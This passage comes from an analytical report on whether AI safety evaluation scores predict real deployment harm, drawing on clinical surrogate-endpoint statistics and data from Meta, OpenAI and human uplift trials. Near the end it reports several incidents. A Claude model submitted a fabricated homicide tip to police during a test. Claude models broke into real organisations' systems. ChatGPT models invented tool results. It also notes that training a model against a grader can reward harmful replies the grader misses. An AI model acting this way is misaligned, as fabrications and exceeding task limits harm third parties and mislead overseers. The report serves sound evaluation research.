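Two of their explanations for such failures are familiar from Prentice's criteria: the drug may act on survival directly, and some patients may be healthier on both measures. The third, which they consider the most important, is that doctors see the surrogate and respond to it, for example by giving stronger treatment to patients who still have a tumour after the first drugs. If the stronger treatment works, a drug with a lower response rate may lead to the same survival as a drug with a higher response rate, even if the surrogate is perfect.

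AI developers adjust safeguards in response to scores. A model that does worse on a biology safety test may get stricter filters at launch and cause no more harm than its predecessor. A researcher who later compared scores with harm across models would find a weak relationship, even though the test had correctly identified a risk that the filters then reduced.

### How large must the change in score be?

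R² measures how well a surrogate predicts, but investigators disagree about how high it should be. Weir and Taylor note that some agencies set cut-offs, although the right level probably depends on the context. In practice, investigators have been lenient. The systematic review *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found 47 studies in which researchers declared the time until a cancer progresses a valid surrogate for survival. Only 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument at all.

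*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) describes a further objection to relying on a surrogate. Investigators who measure survival directly can make their estimate as precise as they like by enrolling more patients. If they instead predict survival from a surrogate with an R² below 1, some uncertainty remains however large the new trial is. Similarly, adding questions to a safety evaluation can't remove the uncertainty in predicting harm from its score.

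*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. To find it, investigators draw the fitted line and the limits around it within which 95 percent of new trials should fall. The threshold is the smallest surrogate effect at which both limits are on the beneficial side of zero. A weaker relationship has wider limits and therefore a higher threshold.

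*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) used two sets of ten trials to calculate how large a treatment's effect on a surrogate must be to predict any benefit for survival. For early disease, the surrogate was survival without a recurrence, and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93. A new treatment would therefore have to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7 percent. This assumes that investigators know the effect on the surrogate exactly. Since they only estimate it, the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

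For advanced disease the threshold was 0.86, but it depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients in which the treatment had worked unusually well. Without that trial, the correlation between the two effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the threshold fell to 0.77, so a new drug would need a 23 percent reduction instead of 14 percent. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it. They also warned that the thresholds might not apply to newer drugs that work differently from chemotherapy.

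Later evidence supports that caution. The 2022 review compares two estimates of R² for the time until progression in advanced colorectal cancer. R² was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients had few other drugs available after their cancer progressed, and 0.46 in a more recent set of 22 trials. The definition of the surrogate had not changed. The review attributes the drop to more effective treatments after progression, which weaken the link between progression and death.

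### Treating each product change as a trial

Schultzberg applies this approach to changes in AI products and distinguishes four levels at which a score can be valid.

| Level | Unit of comparison | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A single reply | The grader agrees with human reviewers |
| Cross-system | A model | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | A user within one live test | Score and outcome for each user |
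| Trial | A change to the product | Effects on score and outcome for many past changes |

Most validation of AI evaluations checks whether they score individual replies correctly or rank whole models correctly, but a developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether a change in score predicts a change in deployment. Suppose a grader agrees with human reviewers on 95 percent of replies, and its scores correctly rank a safe model above a dangerous one. The developer still would not know whether an update that lowers the failure rate on the evaluation from 1.2 to 1.0 percent makes users safer.

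Schultzberg gives a two-part proof that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy can disagree completely. In the first part, each change raises the score by one or two points and raises or lowers the outcome by one point, with all four combinations equally likely. Within each change, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the score, as Prentice requires. But the outcome is as likely to worsen when the score rises by two points as when it rises by one.

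This could happen if each update made a model more cautious in a different area. Caution might prevent harm when users ask about drug doses, but a cautious refusal might leave people in crisis worse off. Even if each update affected harm only by making the model more cautious, a developer comparing updates would find that more caution sometimes reduced harm and sometimes increased it.

Schultzberg constructs the opposite case, in which each change affects the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, but Prentice's fourth criterion fails for every change. Suppose an update makes a model more reliable on all requests. The developer grades one random reply per user, and any harm comes from a different reply. Among users with the same grade, those on the new version are still safer, so the criterion fails. But the average grade improves whenever the model becomes safer, so a developer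 could rely on it to compare updates.

The proof shows that each case can occur, but not how often. The example of complete response in breast cancer suggests that the first kind of failure, at least, is a problem in practice. The second case is encouraging for AI developers because their test conversations nearly always differ from their users' conversations.

We can learn from past changes only if they and the new change belong to the same intervention class, a set of changes that share one relationship between score and outcome. Schultzberg calls this comparability assumption the strongest in his paper. Prompt revisions might form one class and replacements of the underlying model another.

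### How noise hides a relationship

Schultzberg's running example is the customer-support agent, and the outcome is the share of problems that stay solved. The figures are invented. The team has a log of 200 past changes, each with an offline score and a live test. On average, a change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05 points. The standard deviation of the true effects is 2 points for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome, and the true R² between the two effects is 0.6.

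The team would see a much weaker relationship, because it only has estimates of these effects. The offline test has a standard error of 1 point, so the observed score changes have a variance of 5, of which 4 is real and 1 is noise. In the live tests the standard error is 0.3 points, as large as the real variation, so only half of the observed variance is real. The noise shrinks R² by both ratios:

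observed R² = 0.6 × (4 ÷ 5) × (0.09 ÷ 0.18) = 0.24

A team that relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might discard a useful score. Subtracting the known noise variance from each measured variance before calculating R² reduces this error. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 changes, the correction removed most of the bias. When the true value was 0.5 and noise was as large as the real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

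The correction can make a mediocre score look nearly perfect if the errors are correlated. This may happen when a team grades the same live conversations it uses to measure the outcome, although doing so provides the matched pairs that Prentice's criteria require. In the simulations, the true value was 0.6, but the average corrected estimate was 0.86 when the correlation between the errors was 0.3, and 0.98 when it was 0.5.

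### The threshold formula

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule, or gate, that sorts new changes into three groups. The team ships a change if, given its score, the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most some limit, such as 10 percent. It drops a change if the chance of an improvement is at most 10 percent. It sends everything else to a live test. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the shipping threshold is

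s* = μS + (z√v − μY) × A ÷ C

The quantities in the formula have the following meanings and values in the example:

- μS and μY are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, 0.5 and 0.05 points.
- C is the covariance of the true effects, about 0.465. It is larger when score and outcome move together more strongly.
- A is the variance of the observed score changes, 5, including the noise in the new measurement.
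- v is the variance in the outcome effect that remains once the team knows the score change. It equals 0.09 − C² ÷ A, or about 0.047, and its square root is 0.216 points.
- z is set by the accepted risk. At 10 percent it is 1.28, because a normal variable has a 10 percent chance of falling more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean.

For the risk to be 10 percent, the predicted improvement in the outcome has to be z√v, or about 0.277 points. The average observed score change of 0.5 points predicts an improvement of 0.05 points, which leaves 0.227. Each additional observed point predicts a further improvement of C ÷ A, or about 0.093 points, so the score change has to be 2.44 points above average. The threshold is therefore 2.94 points.

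By the same reasoning, the team drops changes that score below −3.02 points. It ships 14 percent of changes, drops 6 percent and tests the remaining 80 percent live. If it shipped every change in this class without scoring it, 43 percent would fail to improve the outcome. Of the changes it ships based on the score, about 5 percent fail, because most of them clear the threshold by some margin.

Even with an R² of 0.6, the score replaces only one live test in five. At an R² of 0.3, the shipping threshold rises to 4.84 points, and only 3 percent of changes pass it. At 0.9, it falls to 1.85 points, and 27 percent pass. With R² at 0.6, halving the noise in the offline test lowers the threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling the noise raises it to 5.18.

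Following Burzykowski and Buyse, Schultzberg calls s* a surrogate threshold effect. Unlike the colorectal thresholds, it already allows for the error in measuring the new change.

These figures assume that the team knows the true averages, variances and covariance. It has to estimate them from its log, and some logs are misleading by chance. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs each of 100, 200 and 400 past changes, with a target error of 5 percent, meaning that at most one shipped change in 20 should fail to improve the outcome. The fitted gates had an average error rate of about 3 percent, but 20 percent of them exceeded the target with 100 past changes, 13 percent with 200 and 6 percent with 400. The worst gate had an error rate of 17 percent. A team has only one log and can't tell from it whether its gate exceeds the target.

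### When the grader treats two versions differently

Adding test questions reduces random noise but doesn't correct a biased grader. Suppose the grader passes 90 percent of good replies and fails 95 percent of bad ones, whichever version wrote them. Every measured difference between versions is then 15 percent smaller than the true difference, so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. The score still predicts the outcome equally well, because every change shrinks by the same factor.

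A change in score can mislead when the grader is less accurate on one version than on the other. In Schultzberg's example, the share of good replies rises from 63 to 65 percent, but the grader recognises only 87 percent of the new version's good replies, compared with 90 percent of the old version's.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that pass | 56.70% | 56.55% |
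| Bad replies that pass | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. If the team knows only that the grader's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Testing on more questions would make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

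Such differences are plausible because language models tend to favour their own text. A grader from the same family as the new model might therefore score its replies more leniently than the old model's. To detect this, a team needs human labels on replies from both versions, not just a single agreement rate from an earlier model.

In safety testing, the dangerous error is a score that improves when the model has become more harmful. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful replies from 2 to 3 percent but also makes them subtler. If the grader catches 90 percent of the old model's harmful replies and half of the new model's, the measured rate falls from 1.8 to 1.5 percent. Training a model against a grader could easily have this effect, since it rewards harmful replies that the grader misses.

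### Pooling different kinds of change

Schultzberg shows that pooling different classes of change, such as prompt edits and model replacements, can produce a correlation between score and outcome even when the two are unrelated within each class. Teams will be tempted to pool because they need many past changes for the analysis. Suppose score and outcome are unrelated within each of two classes, with a variance of 1 for each measure, and the average effect on both is −3 in one class and +3 in the other. The pooled R² is then 0.81, but only because both averages differ between the classes, so the score helps predict the outcome only by indicating a change's class, which the team already knows.

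A less extreme simulation combines two classes of changes, one resembling prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and one resembling model replacements, with an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² of 0.27 describes neither class. With a target error of 5 percent, a gate fitted to the pooled data lets about a tenth of the model replacements ship, and 10.6 percent of those fail to improve the outcome. A gate fitted only to model replacements would have sent all of them to a live test.

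Schultzberg therefore wants teams to define their classes before estimating anything. This can still fail if a class contains an unnoticed mixture of different kinds of changes. In one of his simulations, a fifth of the changes followed a different and much weaker relationship. The pooled R² was estimated almost correctly at 0.34, but 26 percent of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 10 percent.

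Cancer researchers face the same difficulty with different types of drug. *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* analyses trials of five classes of treatment for advanced colorectal cancer, drawn from a review of 101 trials, and lets the relationship between surrogate and survival differ by class. These hierarchical models estimate a separate line for each class but pull poorly measured lines towards the others. They may suit developers with several small classes, provided the classes are similar.

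A dataset from Meta shows how much the class can matter. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected 489 comparisons between versions of an AI assistant from 27 live experiments. Each comparison included the change in an offline score and the change in how much people used the assistant. To produce the score, a classifier rated replies to a fixed set of conversations by how likely the user was to come back within six hours.

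The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the method was finalized. The raw score gave a definite prediction in 72 of them. The live result matched the prediction in 24, went in the opposite direction in 31, and was inconclusive in 17. All 31 reversals came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. Within a tier, 23 of the raw score's 40 predictions were right and none were reversed.

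Li and colleagues also tested a calibrated score, which combined the raw score with other information available before the experiment, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier. Of its 75 predictions, 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Within a tier, 25 of 42 predictions were right, hardly better than with the raw score. The correction therefore depended on past experiments with models from different tiers, and a team that had tested only prompt edits could not have learned it. Li and colleagues recommend the calibrated score for choosing which candidates to test live, but they still base launch decisions on the experiments.

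### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried his full method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. From 4,873 experiments, he removed those from a period when the randomisation had failed and those with too few readers. He used one change of headline from each of the remaining 183. The offline score was a language model's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

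About 93 percent of the variance in the score changes and 74 percent of the variance in the click changes was real, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. But the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a risk of 10 percent, the fitted shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change was 100, so the gate sent all 183 changes to a live test. Schultzberg also looked at ten classes of headline separately, but with only 9 to 27 changes in each, he could neither establish nor rule out a relationship.

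The result is weaker evidence against offline scores than it appears, because the score and the outcome measured different things. A clear headline may satisfy readers' curiosity without a click. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately to show that a precise score can still be useless for prediction. The test shows that the method can reject a bad score when it has enough data, but not that it can approve a good one, since no change passed.

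A score for refusing forbidden requests could be precise and still not predict harm in deployment, if most of that harm came from bad advice on permitted requests.

### From product metrics to safety

Much of this carries over to safety evaluations. A developer can ask whether past improvements in a score coincided with less harm, correct for noise, check the grader on both versions, and analyze different kinds of update separately. When the relationship is weak or uncertain, the rule sends more changes to a live test, which is a sensible default. But a live test of a dangerous model is itself a risk, so holding back the release may be the safer default.

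Schultzberg studied product metrics, which track events common enough to measure in every experiment, but serious harm is much rarer. Suppose harm follows one conversation in 1,000, and updates typically move that rate by a tenth, or 10 cases per 100,000 conversations. A live test with 100,000 conversations on each version would measure the change with a standard error of about 14 cases. With the same offline noise as in the support example, a true R² of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.16. With 10,000 conversations per version, it would be measured as about 0.02, so a strongly predictive score would look much like the Upworthy score. The correction would have to subtract noise with about 20 times the variance of the real changes.

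The accepted risk is also different. A support team may tolerate a 10 percent chance that a change does not help. Lowering that to 1 percent would raise the support example's shipping threshold from 2.94 to about 5.4 points, and only 1.5 percent of changes would pass. Such a strict limit also depends on the extreme tail of the assumed normal distribution, where a log of 200 changes contains almost no evidence. The rule limits only the chance of a worse outcome, not its severity, so it treats a change that might slightly annoy users the same as one that is equally likely to help someone build a weapon.

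Safety logs are also incomplete, because developers try not to release models that fail their tests. Schultzberg examined logs that contain only changes with a good enough score. In his example, the noise correction removed more variation than the log contained, and a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 1. His method for repairing the estimate requires knowing the rule that decided which changes went ahead. That rule would be hard to reconstruct if the release decision rested partly on expert judgement. Logs also lack outcome data for changes released on their score alone.

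The hardest obstacle is that there are too few comparable releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would take well over a decade to reach 100. An estimate based on even ten releases would be fragile. In the colorectal analysis, one small trial out of ten changed the threshold substantially. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, the standard fitting procedure reached a solution in only 44 percent of runs when there were ten trials with similar effects, compared with 98 percent when there were 50. Major releases also combine new training, safeguards and features, so there is little reason to expect that they share one relationship between score and harm.

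It is easier to test whether scores predict deployment outcomes for smaller updates. A developer may revise system prompts, adjust filters or repeat a safety-training step dozens of times, and could test many of these changes live to see whether changes in the score predict changes in the rate of bad outputs. If they do, that might justify shipping the next prompt revision on its score, but not a new model, as the reversed predictions at Meta show.

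## What is the deployment outcome, and can it be measured?

The arrhythmia trial exposed a bad surrogate because its investigators knew which patients had died. A developer validating a safety score likewise needs to measure the true endpoint. The rate of bad outputs in live use is the easiest candidate to measure, but it describes the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

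### Bad outputs, user decisions and harm

"Deployment outcome" can mean bad outputs, what users do with them, or the harm that follows. Take a model that answers questions about medicines:

| Outcome | Example | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | The model recommends too high a dose | The developer, by grading live conversations |
| User's decision | The user takes that dose | The user, or a researcher who follows users up |
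| Harm | The user falls ill | A doctor, who may never hear about the conversation |

Developers can measure bad outputs on a large scale, as OpenAI does with its production traffic. But they usually can't see what the user then decides, and the harm may come weeks later or fall on someone who never used the model.

The rate of bad outputs is therefore itself a surrogate for harm, even though it comes from real use. In the medicines example, the harm from bad outputs is a product of three rates:

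harm per conversation = share of bad outputs × share of those that users act on × share of those actions that cause harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that an update cuts the number of wrong doses from 2,000 to 1,000 per 100,000 conversations, but the remaining errors are more plausible and the share of users who follow them rises from 10 to 30 percent. The number of people who take a wrong dose then rises from 200 to 300. If one in ten of them falls ill, cases of illness rise from 20 to 30 even though the live rate of bad outputs halves. The formula also leaves out harm after acceptable outputs, for example when a user misreads a correct answer.

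In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with help from a language model. The invitation did not tell them that the model was wrong on some of the questions. On its own, the model had answered about 86 percent of the question pool correctly. Its help made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led even these experts to rely on its wrong answers. A developer who knew only the model's error rate could not tell how many of its errors a doctor would catch.

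### When good scores did not help users

Researchers can measure what people do with a model by running a randomised trial that gives only some participants access to it. In several such trials, models that did well on their own gave users little help.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises two medical examples. In an Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from one of three language models. The models performed strongly alone, but participants who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that participants and models exchanged incomplete information and that participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions. In a trial by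 Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a model also did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model again did well alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial on the risk that AI might help an amateur make a virus, a risk that developers take very seriously. By 2025, frontier models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models of the time, without their safety filters (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks without human guidance.

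Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

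Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly, as 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

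### When scores and human results agreed

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems entirely on a computer. Those with access to language models beat the control group on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

A plausible reason these results differ from the laboratory trial's is that the novices here worked on the same kind of problem that the models were tested on. When a model can produce the whole answer, the user only has to recognise it and pass it on. But a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and a laboratory novice has to carry out the advice by hand, so a model's score covers less of the task.

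Scores can also be too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators assume their test tasks are a good proxy for real ones. The human trials suggest that this assumption can fail in either direction, so a developer cannot apply a standard discount to every score.

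### What a human trial can establish

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials like these, based on five principles. Four of the principles concern whether the trial measures the right thing, whether access to AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is that other researchers should be able to check the work.

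The laboratory trial was well designed to test causation. The researchers assigned participants at random, blocked AI tools for the control group and concealed the assignments from the people who judged the results. Four members of the control group admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The guidelines also recommend fixing the model version throughout a trial. But Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August 2025, so the treatment changed during the trial.

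Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference. There is no firm evidence of a benefit either. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage in growing cells had a p-value of 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold but well above the 0.005 that the guidelines set for new causal claims.

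According to the guidelines, a single trial provides evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general. The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1, a much later model that Anthropic placed between its two weapons thresholds. The result is also only one data point for a trial-level analysis, and it compares AI with no AI rather than one model with another. For that analysis, researchers would have to repeat the trial with several models whose scores differ.

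The public's medical decisions and the laboratory tasks were both stand-ins for harm. Bean's participants responded to written scenarios, so a bad decision made nobody ill. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to. A trial that measured the true endpoint would be unethical, and it would be too small to detect rare harms.

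### Zero failures in a million conversations

Suppose a developer grades n live conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1 million conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 3,000 failures.

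Suppose the model's true failure rate is one in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would contain no failures about 90 percent of the time. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Validating a score is harder still, because the developer has to measure how much the failure rate changes between versions. If an update cut the rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million, a live test would need roughly 470 million graded conversations on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The developer would expect about 47 failures with the old version and 24 with the new one.

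These calculations assume that the grader notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to bad outputs, which a grader can find by reading the conversation. To bound harm the same way, a developer would have to find out what happened to the people involved in each of the n conversations.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

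A test without failures still contains some information about rare ones, because some requests come closer to failing than others. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that produces a refusal 9,999 times may produce dangerous instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict how high these will go in a much larger deployment:

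1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests than the test contained.

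The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that each time requests become ten times rarer, −ln p is multiplied by the same number, which is 0.75 in the invented example below. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 requests, and the other two are forecasts.

| Share of requests at least this risky | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
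|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then be expected to produce the harmful reply about once in 160 attempts, even though the developer might have seen none in the test. Even if each of 100,000 requests has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent.

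Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples of these, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest request, 72 percent were within a factor of ten across all the sample sizes they tried, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). About a third of these forecasts were too low, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

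Forecasts this rough can help a developer distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but they can't show whether an update has halved a risk, which a developer would need to know to validate a score. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the simulated deployment from the same source, and the larger samples were at most a thousand times as large as the smaller ones. Real users may ask for different things, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

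### Direct estimates of rare failures

Several papers from 2026 try to measure small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents direct measurement as a complement to the approach of Jones and colleagues, which is better suited to predicting when rare failures will appear as use grows.

One common technique is importance sampling, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies to a model's replies to a single request. Researchers sample from a model altered to give harmful replies much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to give that reply, the original's rate is one in a million. The researchers can estimate that rate from hundreds of samples instead of many millions.

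The method can fail badly when the altered model almost never produces one kind of harmful reply that the original model gives. Most samples will then miss that kind entirely, and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally a sample will include such a reply, and the correction will give it an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies this problem and tries to reduce it by making the altered model cover all the ways the original can fail.

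Other researchers estimate how often risky requests occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's internal workings. In tests on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, the method found prompts that make a model consume excessive computing resources and estimated how common they are in a reference set. The estimate depends on that reference set, so a developer would still need to know what real users ask. All of these techniques estimate the rate of bad outputs rather than measuring what people do with them.

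### Harms outside the developer's logs

On July 18, 2026, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a real Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

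CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the submission on October 7. That was 81 days after it was made, and the police had not known about it until then. They found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

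The incident happened before any customer was involved, so it isn't strictly a deployment outcome, but records of live use have the same gap. Anthropic had a transcript of the bad output, while only the police could see what happened to the tip. If a detective had followed it up, investigators and a grieving family would have been harmed, and Anthropic's logs would not have recorded it.

Developers can also overlook incidents in their own logs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model might have reached the open internet by mistake. It found three in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real companies or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff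 discovered those transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious. A break-in leaves technical traces such as web addresses, so it is easier to search for than bad advice.

Even when someone notices a harm, they may not be able to trace it to a model. The false tip looked like ordinary spam to the police. A person who falls ill after asking a chatbot for advice might have fallen ill anyway, and a doctor may not ask about the conversation. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no logs.

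Missed cases, like a grader's mistakes, are most misleading when their share differs between versions. Suppose the old version causes 100 cases of harm and the developer learns of 40 percent of them, while the new version causes 120 subtler cases and the developer learns of 30 percent. The developer counts 40 cases before the update and 36 after it, so an offline score that correctly predicted the increase would appear wrong.

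## How well have evaluations predicted production behaviour so far?

Developers rarely learn what harm followed a conversation, so the evidence so far concerns bad outputs rather than harm. In the fullest published check, from OpenAI, Williams and colleagues forecast how often new ChatGPT models would produce bad outputs, then graded live conversations to check the forecasts. They correctly predicted the direction of most large changes, and their forecasts were more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally tests with. For the newest model, however, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

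### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation replays real conversations with a model that is not yet released. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent live conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
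4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on live conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 live replies. An ordinary test score can't be read as a live rate in this way, because evaluators choose the requests for their difficulty. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

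Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The results describe ordinary chat by people who let OpenAI train on their data. The study excluded business customers, outside developers' applications, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

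They compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company uses these prompts in launch decisions, so they are a fair example of an offline safety evaluation. The prompts exist only for disallowed content. The other baseline was the previous model's live rate, which anyone with access to the logs can use as a forecast without running a test.

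### Predicting the direction of change

Nine kinds of disallowed content appear in both the simulation and the challenging prompts, which gives 27 cases across three model changes. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all tracked categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of such changes.

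The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where no model failed on any challenging prompt. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Extremist replies were also very rare in live use, at most 4.6 per 100,000, so a few graded replies could determine whether the measured rate rose or fell. In the other 14 cases, where the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither was clearly better than chance.

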